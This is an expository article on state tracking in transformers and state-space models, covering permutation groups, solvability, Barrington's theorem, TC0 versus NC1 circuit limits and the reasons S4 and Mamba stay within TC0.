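# How Transformers and State-Space Models Track State When Composing Permutations and Other Group Elements

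## The task: composing permutations as a test of state tracking

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date account of a situation through a series of changes. A reader tracks the characters of a novel, and a Python interpreter tracks the variables of a program. Researchers often study this ability in neural networks with a simplified task, in which the network reads a list of permutations (reorderings of a fixed set of objects) and must output the final order of the objects. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, and state-space models (SSMs), a newer family that carries a running memory along the sequence.

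Take three cups, A, B and C, in positions 1, 2 and 3. Write (1 2) for the move that exchanges whatever stands in positions 1 and 2, and (2 3) for the same move on positions 2 and 3. Four swaps in a row go like this:

| Step | Swap | Cups, left to right | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A B C | e (nothing has moved) |
| 1 | (1 2) | B A C | (1 2) |
| 2 | (2 3) | B C A | (1 3 2) |
| 3 | (1 2) | C B A | (1 3) |
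| 4 | (2 3) | C A B | (1 2 3) |

The last column shows the running product, which is the single permutation that combines all the swaps so far. The entry (1 3 2) means that the cup from position 1 is now in position 3, the cup from 3 is in 2, and the cup from 2 is in 1. The running product is the state because anyone who knows it can track later swaps correctly without remembering the earlier ones.

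From here on, the leftmost element of a product acts first, so pq means "do p, then q", or (pq)(i) = q(p(i)). Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use this order because sequence models read their input from left to right. In their example, the permutation 42315 sends the first object to position 4, leaves the second and third where they are, and so on. Following it with 12534 gives 32514, which turns ABCDE into DBAEC. Many mathematicians and some machine-learning papers write products in the opposite order. For example, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) writes π_n ∘ … ∘ π_1 for the product written here as π_1 … π_n.

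### The group vocabulary, on three cups

Three cups have six possible orders, and the six permutations that produce them make up S3. Composing any two of these permutations gives one of the six. One of them, the identity e, changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Composition is also associative, meaning that (pq)r = p(qr). A set with an operation that has these properties is a group. Associativity will matter later because it lets a network compose the permutations in the middle of a list before those at the beginning.

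The order of the elements matters. Applying (1 2) and then (2 3) gives BCA, while applying (2 3) and then (1 2) gives CAB, so these two swaps do not commute. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) notes that S3 is the smallest group with elements that do not commute. A group in which all elements commute is called abelian. The standard examples are the cyclic groups, whose operation is addition modulo k, as with hours on a clock. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) uses cyclic groups for its order-free tasks, in which a model only needs to count how often each input occurred.

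Parity is a part of the S3 state that also doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. In S3, the identity and the two rotations, (1 2 3) and (1 3 2), are even, and the three swaps are odd. The parity of a product is the sum of the parities of its factors, modulo 2, so a model can get the parity of a very long product right while ignoring the order.

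The identity e and the two rotations also form a group by themselves, called a subgroup of S3, and so do e and (1 2). A subgroup H divides the group into equal-sized classes called cosets. The right coset Hq contains every product hq with h in H. The subgroup of rotations has two cosets, the even and the odd permutations. The subgroup H = {e, (1 2)} has three. Applying (1 2) at the start only swaps cups A and B, so the two permutations in each coset put cup C in the same position and differ only in which of the other two positions holds A and which holds B.

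In S3, the product of two odd permutations is even whichever two one picks, so the parity classes can be multiplied and form a group of two elements, called a quotient group. The cup-C classes can't be multiplied this way. Suppose the first half of a list leaves C in position 2, and the second half, run alone from the start, would leave C in position 3. The second half is then either e, which keeps C in position 2, or (1 2), which moves it to position 1, so the two classes don't determine where C ends up. A subgroup H is called normal when its classes can be multiplied, which happens exactly when Hq = qH for every q. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that the right cosets of any subgroup can be updated one step at a time, because (Hq)x = H(qx). One can therefore track cup C alone through the list, but combining summaries of separate stretches requires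 a normal subgroup.

The commutator of x and y is x y x⁻¹ y⁻¹, which equals e exactly when x and y commute. Each swap is its own inverse, so the four swaps in the table form the commutator of (1 2) and (2 3). Their product is (1 2 3), so the cups do not return to where they began. Bar-Natan's *Nobody Solves the Quintic* gives the same value. A group's commutators generate its commutator subgroup. In S3 every commutator is even, since x and x⁻¹ have the same parity, and (1 2 3) generates all three even permutations. The commutator subgroup of S3 is therefore the group of rotations, and the quotient by it is parity. This quotient is called the abelianization, and it is the largest quotient of S3 in which order doesn't matter.

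The rotations commute with each other, so their commutator subgroup contains only the identity. A group is solvable if repeatedly taking commutator subgroups leaves only the identity after finitely many rounds. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a different definition, in which a group is solvable if it has a chain of subgroups from the identity up to the whole group, each normal in the next and with an abelian quotient at each step. Course notes from William & Mary connect the two definitions for finite groups.

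*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* uses S3 to show what solvability means in practice. Every element of S3 can be written as at most one fixed swap followed by at most two rotations, so two simple counters can track the state. The first holds a parity bit and flips it whenever the input contains the swap. The second counts rotations modulo 3, forwards if the parity bit is even and backwards if it is odd. The operations within each counter commute, so the order of the inputs matters only because the parity bit sets the direction of the second counter.

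### Why S5 stalls

S4 is also solvable, though breaking it down takes one more step. The University of Michigan's *Solvable Groups* worksheet gives the sequence S4 ⊃ A4 ⊃ V ⊃ {e}, with 24, 12, 4 and 1 elements. A4 is the group of even permutations of four objects, and V contains the identity and the three permutations that swap two separate pairs.

With five objects, the first round again removes the odd permutations, reducing S5, with 120 elements, to A5, with 60. The second round removes nothing, which can be shown starting from the commutator of (1 2 3) and (3 4 5), two three-object rotations that share only object 3. The first rotation takes object 2 to 3, and the second takes it on to 4. The inverse of the first leaves it at 4, and the inverse of the second returns it to 3. Following the other four objects in the same way gives (2 3 5), another three-object rotation. Renaming the objects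 produces every such rotation, so all of them are commutators of elements of A5. Conrad's *Simplicity of An* proves that they generate A5. The commutator subgroup of A5 is therefore A5 itself, and the process never reaches the identity.

The trick needs five objects. With four, any two three-object rotations share at least two objects, and their commutator is either the identity or a pair of separate swaps, so taking commutators reduces A4 to V.

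A5 has no useful quotients either. A normal subgroup has to be a union of conjugacy classes (sets of elements that turn into one another when an element of the group relabels the objects), and in A5 these have sizes 1, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The size of a subgroup must also divide the size of the group, which is 60, and Conrad observes that the only sums of these numbers that include the 1 and divide 60 are 1 and 60 themselves. So A5 has no coarser group-valued summary, like parity, that a model could compute first and refine afterwards. S5 does have parity, but its even permutations form A5, so the same obstacle remains after a model has computed parity.

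### What the network has to do

The word problem for a group, as the term is used here, is to compute the product of any given sequence of its elements. In algebra, the name often refers to the problem of deciding whether the product is the identity. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) notes that computing the product also answers that question. *Complex KDA* (2026), like most experiments, also requires the model to recover the product of every prefix, not only that of the full sequence.

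The usual set-up represents each group element as one token, the basic unit of a language model's input, so S5 has 120 input tokens and 120 possible answers. Merrill and colleagues treat the problem as tagging: at position i the network predicts the product of the first i elements, without access to later ones. In the cups example, the input (1 2), (2 3), (1 2), (2 3) has the targets (1 2), (1 3 2), (1 3), (1 2 3). Merrill and colleagues chose this format to make learning as easy as possible, since a sequence of length 100 gives 100 graded answers, and the early ones involve only a few factors.

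Later experiments have mostly kept to this pattern. Li and colleagues generate a million distinct sequences of length 100 for each of S3 and S5, and train on 90% of them. Their default network is Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Zhang and Li use the same sequence length, again with a loss at every position, and one of their standard transformers has four layers and 3.16 million parameters. They usually draw each element independently and uniformly from the whole group, so every state is equally likely at every position. Blind guessing is therefore right one time in 6 for S3, one in 60 for A5 and one in 120 for S5, however long the sequence.

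The choice of inputs can change how much state tracking a given accuracy requires. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* uses only the four swaps of neighbouring objects as inputs for S5, still with 120 output classes. Every input is odd, so the parity of the state equals the parity of the position in the sequence. A model can therefore use position alone to rule out half the classes and reach an accuracy of 1 in 60 without tracking state. With inputs drawn uniformly from the full group, the same accuracy requires tracking the combined parity of all the inputs read so far.

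As controls for A5, Merrill and colleagues use two other groups with 60 elements: addition modulo 60, which is abelian, and the product of A4 with addition modulo 5, which is solvable but not abelian. All three tasks have the same number of tokens and answers, so any difference in difficulty must come from how the elements multiply.

### Why permutations stand in for other tasks

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current input. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) considers what each input does to all the states at once, rather than only to the current one. For a light switch, the input "toggle" is the map that sends on to off and off to on. Reading a sequence of inputs then amounts to composing their maps, and applying the composite map to the starting state gives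 the final state. If every map has an inverse, the maps generate a group of permutations of the states. A Rubik's Cube is a large example, in which each of the six face turns permutes the 48 stickers that can move.

Some inputs are irreversible. Writing a 1 into a memory cell, for example, erases the old content, and no later input can recover it. Such maps still compose, and together with the identity they form a monoid, which is like a group except that its elements need not have inverses. Groups therefore cover the part of state tracking in which updates rearrange information without erasing it. This part includes the hardest cases, such as S5, in a sense that circuit complexity makes precise.

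S5 appears directly in ordinary programs. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a Python list with one 1 and four 0s, followed by lines that swap two entries, such as `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`. Finding where the 1 ends up after any number of swaps means following one object through a product in S5. The same problem can be posed in English with five people who keep trading coins, where all but one of the coins are dimes.

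Their chess example is more complicated. It starts with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. After these twelve moves, the two black pieces have changed places and every other piece is where it started. Since a queen can make any move that a rook can, the sequence is legal whichever of the two squares holds the rook. Similar sequences exchange other pairs, and every permutation of five objects can be built from exchanges. Any list of S5 elements can therefore be translated into a list of chess moves, and the rook ends on a8 exactly when the first object has returned to its place.

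The chess proof ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. It also relies on a notation that gives only the source and target squares of each move. Standard chess notation names the piece as well, which may make the tracking easier. Whether a real task is as hard as S5 can therefore depend on how it is written down. Merrill and colleagues make the same point about stories, noting that their coin-trading version of an entity-tracking test contains the hard problem but one published format does not.

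It is also unclear how often real tasks need S5. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), sorts program updates into four tiers. In the easiest, a variable gets its value once and keeps it. In the second, the program overwrites variables with new constants. In the third, a variable's new value depends on its old one, as in x = x + 5 with wrap-around. In the fourth, variables swap contents with each other, and only this tier goes beyond solvable groups. Four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) do well on the first two tiers but fall to chance on the last two between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

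To find evidence that this matters outside the benchmark, the same study measured the sensitivity of real Python functions, meaning the number of steps at which changing a variable could still alter the final output. Many of the functions scored very high, like the two harder tiers. But high sensitivity only indicates that information persists and keeps interacting, which is true even of a parity counter. The result supports testing models on groups in general, but provides much less evidence about how often ordinary code needs a non-solvable group.

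### Transformers and state-space models

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through L layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. In attention, position i forms a weighted average of vectors computed from positions 1 to i, with weights that depend on how well a "query" vector at i matches a "key" vector at each of those positions. The feedforward part, a small network usually called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

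Each layer has its own weights, which are the same at every position. The number of layers, L, does not grow with the input, so a list of a thousand swaps goes through as many layers as a list of ten. A network that composed one permutation per layer would run out of layers on a long list. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer may read thousands of tokens with as few as six layers, so if it solves long word problems, it cannot be composing the elements one at a time.

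An SSM layer keeps a vector h, its hidden state, and updates it at each token:

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

Here x_i is the input vector at position i. The transition matrix A_i acts on the old state, and B_i brings in the new input. The layer's output is another linear function of h_i and x_i, and nonlinear operations come only after the layer, outside the recurrence. Because the update is linear in h, the state is a sum over the inputs so far, each multiplied by all later transition matrices. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a computer can evaluate these products in parallel. A classical recurrent neural network (RNN) applies a nonlinear function at every step, so it can implement an automaton's rule directly but is harder to parallelize.

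Two common SSMs, S4 and Mamba, restrict A_i in different ways. S4 uses the same matrix at every position. Mamba's matrix changes with the input but is always diagonal, so it only rescales each coordinate of h. If h marks the position of cup A with a single 1 among three entries, the swap (1 2) requires a matrix that exchanges the first two entries, which no diagonal matrix does. Each new matrix multiplies the state on the left, so after two steps the old state has been multiplied by A_2 A_1, the reverse of the written order for group elements.

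### Probes and patches

Accuracy alone does not show how a network gets its answers, so researchers mainly use two tools to find out. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations (the vectors inside it) while the network itself stays fixed. At each layer, Li and colleagues train one probe to predict the running product and another to predict its parity, then test both on sequences that were not used to train them. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in a form that a linear map can read, but not that the network uses it. Low probe accuracy is even weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier misses.

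Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the network on a clean sequence and a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with some activations replaced by those from the clean run. If the prediction changes to the clean answer, the replaced activations carry information that the prediction depends on. Li and colleagues corrupt only the first permutation, which always changes the answer because two products in a group that differ only in their first element are never equal. They score how much of the network's preference for the clean answer over the corrupted one is restored, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In their main experiments, they replace the activations at one layer for every position up to t, then vary t and the layer to find which positions hold the needed information at each depth.

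Such a map narrows down the possible algorithms but doesn't identify a single one. Li and colleagues describe the pattern each candidate algorithm should produce as a necessary but not sufficient condition for using that algorithm, since a network may match the pattern and still compute its intermediate results differently. The outcome also depends on the corrupted input. If it has the same parity as the clean input, for instance, patching cannot detect whether the network relies on parity.

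## Circuit-complexity limits on composing permutations

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can compose long lists of permutations only if much of the work can happen in parallel. Circuit complexity studies which problems allow this, using Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. Permutations can be encoded as bits, and seven bits are enough for an element of S5. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a fully parallel computation takes. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits, one for each input length n.

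### TC0 and NC1

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Polynomial size means at most about n^c gates for inputs of length n, where c is fixed. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and all but NOT can read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs turns it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least k of the remaining inputs are 1.

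For example, threshold gates can be used to compute the parity of a product of four permutations. Let T_k be the gate that outputs true when at least k of the four are odd. The product is odd exactly when (T_1 and not T_2) or (T_3 and not T_4) holds. A product of a thousand permutations needs a thousand threshold gates instead of four, but they all run in parallel, so the depth stays the same.

NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow in proportion to log n. They can compute parity by combining neighbouring bits in pairs, then pairing the results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand bits. The same method works for any finite group because the group's multiplication table is finite, so a small circuit of fixed depth can multiply two elements. Each round halves the number of elements left to multiply, so the word problem for every finite group, including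 S5, is in NC1.

NC1 contains all of TC0, because a tree of two-input gates can also count. To add n bits, it repeatedly replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum. Each round takes constant depth and removes about a third of the numbers, so after roughly log n rounds only two remain, and an ordinary addition finishes the count. The standard conjecture is that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0. A smaller class, ACC0, will matter for solvable groups. Its circuits also have constant depth and polynomial size, but they have gates that count modulo a fixed number, such as 2 or 6, instead of majority gates. *Topology inside NC1* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) places TC0 between ACC0 and NC1.

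### Barrington's theorem

Composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. David Barrington proved this in *Bounded-Width Polynomial-Size Branching Programs Recognize Exactly Those Languages in NC1* (1989). The theorem was surprising because a machine whose memory has only five possible states seems too weak even to count.

The proof translates an NC1 circuit into a list of permutations. Each entry comes from an instruction that reads one input bit and emits one permutation if the bit is 1 and another if it is 0. Let α be a 5-cycle, a permutation that moves all five objects around a single loop. A list represents "true" if its product is α and "false" if its product is the identity e. A single input bit takes one instruction, which emits α for 1 and e for 0.

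The choice of 5-cycle doesn't matter. For any other 5-cycle β, some relabelling σ of the five objects gives σ⁻¹ασ = β. Multiplying the output of the first instruction by σ⁻¹ on the left, and that of the last by σ on the right, therefore changes a product of α to β without lengthening the list. A product of e stays the same, since σ⁻¹eσ = e.

This also gives NOT. We can switch the program from α to α⁻¹, which is another 5-cycle, and then multiply the output of the last instruction by α on the right. "True" then gives α⁻¹α = e, and "false" gives α.

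For AND, suppose that f and g are two conditions that already have programs. Run the program for f with α, the program for g with β, the program for f again with α⁻¹, and the program for g again with β⁻¹. The combined product is:

| f | g | Product |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | α β α⁻¹ β⁻¹ |
| true | false | α e α⁻¹ e = e |
| false | true | e β e β⁻¹ = e |
| false | false | e |

Only the first row leaves a commutator. It has to be a 5-cycle again, or the next gate could not use it. Barrington's choice was α = (1 2 3 4 5) and β = (1 3 5 4 2). Following each object through the four permutations gives these positions:

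| Object | After α | After β | After α⁻¹ | After β⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Object 1 ends in position 3, 3 in 2, 2 in 5, 5 in 4, and 4 in 1. The commutator is therefore (1 3 2 5 4), a 5-cycle, and the relabelling (2 3)(4 5) turns it back into α. OR can be built from AND and NOT, because "f or g" means the same as "not (not f and not g)".

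Each AND or OR uses both of its input programs twice, so the list grows at most fourfold with each level of the circuit. A circuit of depth d therefore gives a list of at most 4^d permutations. If d = c log₂ n, this is n^(2c), a polynomial in n. For example, an AND of 1,024 bits takes a tree of depth 10 and a list of 4^10 = 1,048,576 permutations, or 1,024². If depth grew faster than log n, the list would outgrow every polynomial.

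Each entry in the list depends on a single input bit, so the translation needs almost no depth. Constant-depth threshold circuits for the S5 word problem would therefore give such circuits for every problem in NC1. The S5 word problem is thus NC1-complete, and it belongs to TC0 only if TC0 = NC1.

The construction also works inside A5, because every 5-cycle is even and so are the relabellings that the proof needs. For instance, (2 3 5) turns α into β, and (2 5)(3 4) turns α into α⁻¹. The A5 word problem is therefore NC1-complete too. The general theorem covers every finite non-solvable group. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) credit this theorem to Barrington and Denis Thérien.

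Tracking just one of the five objects is no easier than tracking all five. The product of Barrington's list is either e or a 5-cycle, and a 5-cycle moves every object, so checking whether object 1 ends in its original place distinguishes the two. Allender and colleagues describe the program as five bits, exactly one of which is 1, with each permutation moving the 1 around. The Python list in the previous section represents the same five bits.

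### Why solvable groups escape

In a solvable group, taking commutators repeatedly eventually leaves only the identity, e. The commutator of two different swaps in S3 is a rotation, so an AND of two input bits can use a rotation to stand for "true". An AND of two such gates then has to take the commutator of two rotations, but rotations in S3 commute, so the result is e whatever the input bits are. In S4, the same tree of ANDs works for one more level before its output is always e.

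A program in S3 can compute an AND by nesting commutators lopsidedly, bringing in one input bit at a time, because the commutator of a rotation and a swap is again a rotation. Each step uses the previous program twice and adds two instructions, which roughly doubles the length. An AND of 64 bits therefore takes 3 × 2^63 − 2 instructions, compared with 4^6 = 4,096 for the balanced tree in S5.

Barrington's trick fails for S3, which doesn't by itself prove that the S3 word problem is easier, but a constant-depth circuit can compute the two S3 counters from the previous section at all positions in parallel. For each position, threshold gates count the swaps up to that point and find the parity. Further counting gates then add up the rotations modulo 3, with the sign of each rotation set by the parity at its position.

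In the cups example, we can use (1 2) as the fixed swap and (1 2 3) as the rotation, so (2 3) is the swap followed by two rotations. The parities after each of the four swaps are odd, even, odd, even. Steps 2 and 4 each contribute two rotations, and the parity is even after both, so the rotations add up to 2 + 2 = 4, or 1 modulo 3. The final parity is even, so the product is a single rotation, (1 2 3), as in the earlier table.

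A more complicated solvable group needs more of these stages, but the number depends on the group, not on the length of the list. According to Allender and colleagues, products in solvable groups can be computed in ACC0, and therefore also in TC0. This result covers both 60-element control groups from the previous section.

### Why a fixed-depth transformer is a shallow circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, provided the transformer stores each number in O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n. That is enough bits to store a position in the list or a count of its elements.

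Each layer can be written as a circuit of constant depth. A function of O(log n) bits has a lookup table with 2^O(log n) rows, which is polynomial in n, and a circuit can store such a table at constant depth. With a list of 1,024 elements and ten bits per number, for example, the table for a function of two numbers has about a million rows. Such tables can compute the feedforward part, which works on one vector of fixed width at a time, and the match between one query and one key. Only the weighted average in attention combines information from the whole list. It requires adding up to n numbers, which threshold gates can do at constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant.

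If such a transformer solved the S5 or A5 word problem at every length, an NC1-complete problem would be in TC0, so the two classes would be equal. A similar argument, given in the next section, applies to the state-space models S4 and Mamba.

The result depends on how one idealizes the network. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists attention type, numerical precision, masking and number of layers among the choices that matter. If each position can attend to only one other position (unique hard attention), the transformer falls into AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates. He et al. also use AC0 for transformers whose precision doesn't grow with n.

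AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, and this result is unconditional. Solving the word problem in S3 or S5 also gives the parity of the product, so these weaker transformers cannot solve either problem at every length. They cannot do so for A5 either, because Barrington's construction can express parity as a product in A5. Whether the group is solvable therefore makes no difference for these models.

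At the lengths in most experiments, the log-precision model describes real networks better than the constant-precision model, and it does not rule out composing elements of solvable groups. Real networks strictly have constant precision, because they use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, but numbering the positions in a list of 100 elements takes only seven.

### Depth that grows with log n

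Merrill and Sabharwal later showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer whose number of layers grows only in proportion to log n can recognize every regular language, the kind that finite automata recognize. It can therefore compose the elements of any finite group. The network doesn't need new weights for longer lists, because it can repeat the same block of layers more times.

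This follows from the same tree that puts the word problem in NC1. Doubling the list adds one round of pairwise composition, so going from 100 elements to a million raises the number of rounds from 7 to 20. Widening the network doesn't help in the same way, because a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially. A later section describes how attention can carry out the rounds.

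By this theorem, a network with a fixed number of layers can handle lists whose length is exponential in its depth, so the impossibility result from circuit complexity is no reason to expect a twelve-layer model to fail on 100 permutations.

### Is TC0 really smaller than NC1?

The impossibility result for S5 and A5 relies on these conditions:

- TC0 and NC1 are different classes.
- The same model handles every list, with a fixed number of layers and O(log n) bits of precision, and runs a fixed number of times before it answers.
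- The lists can be arbitrarily long.
- The answer has to be right for every list.

TC0 ≠ NC1 still appears to be unproved in early December 2026, although AI systems have recently settled many other questions in complexity theory. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-written results up to October 7, includes proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of the claim that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but it has no entry for TC0 versus NC1. *The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026) still states the limit on S5 with the condition "unless TC0 = NC1".

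The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't settle it either, because they concern algebraic circuits, which build polynomials by addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean circuits, so the result does not carry over to the corresponding Boolean question.

Widely used hardness assumptions can turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI released a faster algorithm that refutes it. Many other hardness results depended on the hypothesis, but Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that its failure doesn't make them false.

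If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the proof that transformers can't compose permutations in S5 would no longer hold. Transformers might still be unable to do it, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem places them inside TC0 without showing that they can solve every problem in TC0.

Mathematicians can prove much less without the conjecture. Allender and colleagues note that nobody has ruled out that constant-depth circuits with gates for counting modulo a composite number, such as 6, can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. For threshold circuits of any fixed depth d, the best general lower bounds apply only to the number of wires. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) cites a proof that parity requires n^(1+c^(−d)) wires for a fixed c > 1. The known value of c is about 2.41, so the bound at depth 5 is roughly n^1.012. Nag raises the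 exponent to nearly 3, but only for depth-two circuits and a specially constructed problem.

Yet even a modest improvement in the general bound could be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow if a bound of the same form held for every c above 1 for certain NC1-complete problems, such as the S5 word problem. Their argument relies on cutting a long product into short blocks. If constant-depth circuits of polynomial size could solve the problem, one could apply them to each block, then to blocks of the resulting products, and so on. This would give a circuit for the whole list with only slightly more than n wires, which the improved bound would rule out.

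In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu instead studied how much information each position can pass on to later ones. They proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer with L layers in which each position sees only earlier ones needs vectors whose dimension grows polynomially with n to compose L functions in sequence. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. This confirms that depth matters for composition, but it doesn't establish the S5 limit, because their task fixes the number of functions and makes the functions themselves larger as the input grows. In the word problem, a longer input only adds more permutations of the same five objects, and a finite table is enough to compose any fixed number L of them.

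### Fixed models, long lists and exact answers

He and colleagues prove that running a transformer a constant number of times still amounts to a constant-depth circuit. Filler tokens don't help, since they make the computation wider but not deeper. However, a model can solve the word problem for any finite group if it writes down the running product after each element and reads it back before taking the next one, because it then makes one pass per element.

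The theorem also doesn't establish failure at any particular length. In its standard form, the conjecture implies that every TC0 circuit family for the A5 word problem makes mistakes at infinitely many lengths. He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version, in which every such family makes mistakes at every sufficiently large length. Under either version, a given network could first fail at length 50 or at length 50 million.

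For uniformly random lists in A5, the assumption that rules out exact answers on every list also rules out 99% accuracy, which would be good enough for most purposes. Building on 2013 work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, He and colleagues show that for large n, a constant-depth threshold circuit can't exceed the 1/60 accuracy of random guessing by more than a negligible amount.

The proof reduces multiplying a hard list of group elements to multiplying a random one. Given g_1, …, g_n, it draws random group elements h_0, …, h_n and replaces each g_i with h_(i−1)⁻¹ g_i h_i. The new list is uniformly random, whatever the original was. In its product, the middle h's cancel with their inverses, leaving h_0⁻¹ (g_1 … g_n) h_n. Since h_0 and h_n are known, the original product can be recovered from this one.

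Suppose a constant-depth circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. One could then disguise a hard list as many random ones, run the circuit on all of them in parallel, and compare the distribution of its answers with its usual pattern of errors. In A5, this comparison identifies the correct product. The whole procedure would solve every list and still have constant depth, which the assumption rules out.

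In S5, a constant-depth circuit can compute the parity of the product, which doubles the accuracy of guessing from 1/120 to 1/60. Under the same assumption, it can't do noticeably better on uniformly random lists.

The average-case result depends on the distribution of the lists. If almost all of them have at most three elements other than the identity, a constant-depth circuit can find those elements by counting and look up their product in a small table, which gives the right answer almost every time, even in A5. A high score on lists that mostly contain the identity is therefore not evidence against the theorem.

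Trained networks also fail where the theorem would allow them to succeed. He and colleagues trained small transformers on A5, with the correct running product as a target at every position. The models tracked the product up to about position 8 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Going from two layers to four roughly quadrupled the length, consistent with each layer doubling it. The eight-layer model stopped short of the end of the longest lists, which had 128 elements, although it would have reached the end at that rate.

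The same study found a clearer gap for the product of A4 with addition modulo 5. This group is solvable, so constant-depth circuits can solve its word problem. Yet at length 128, the four-layer transformers were right only a quarter of the time. A model would get the same accuracy by computing the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order in which the elements are multiplied, then guessing among the four remaining possibilities.

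Adding depth doesn't guarantee success either. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, transformers with two and six layers solved at most 14.4% of S5 lists of length 40, although the training data included lists of that length. A looped transformer still made mistakes when it repeated its layers once for every element, which gave it more than enough depth.

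## Why S4 and Mamba share the transformer's limit

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, stay inside TC0, the class of constant-depth threshold circuits. Like transformers, they therefore cannot solve the word problem for S5 or A5 at every length unless TC0 = NC1. This limit applies even though an SSM updates its hidden state at every token, so a list of a thousand permutations gets a thousand updates. The transformer's difficulty is that its number of layers stays the same however long the list is.

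### Unrolling the recurrence

An SSM layer computes h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i. If the state starts at zero, substituting each line into the next gives:

h_1 = B_1 x_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

In general, h_i is the sum over all j ≤ i of the terms (A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1)) B_j x_j. Earlier states no longer appear in this formula, so a circuit can compute all the states at once. A list of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 terms in total, but the number of terms grows only polynomially with the length.

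Most of each term is easy to compute. The matrices A_j and B_j depend only on the token at position j, and multiplying B_j by x_j takes a fixed number of operations. Threshold gates can sum as many as n terms at constant depth. The remaining step is computing the product of transition matrices, which can have almost n factors. Merrill and colleagues state a lemma that TC0 circuits can compute the whole layer if they can compute these products and the individual matrices.

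Products of transition matrices are hard to compute in general. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column, so multiplying a list of such matrices is the S5 word problem. S4 and Mamba each restrict the transition matrix in a way that makes the product easy to compute.

S4 uses the same matrix A at every position, so each product is a power of A. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute such powers because a d × d matrix satisfies its characteristic equation, a polynomial equation of degree d. Dividing x^m by that polynomial leaves a remainder of degree less than d, and substituting A for x in the remainder gives A^m. For example, the matrix that moves three entries around a loop satisfies A³ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Since 1,000 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, A^1000 = A. Mereghetti and Palano proved the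 general result for integer matrices in 2000, and Merrill and colleagues extended it to floating-point numbers with O(log n) bits.

Mamba's matrix changes with the token but is always diagonal. Multiplying diagonal matrices only requires multiplying the numbers in each diagonal position, and TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers. Mamba's calculation is even simpler because each diagonal entry has the form exp(δ_k a), where a is a fixed negative number and δ_k is a step size the layer computes from the token. The product of the entries is exp(a(δ_(j+1) + … + δ_i)), so the circuit can add the step sizes instead of multiplying the entries.

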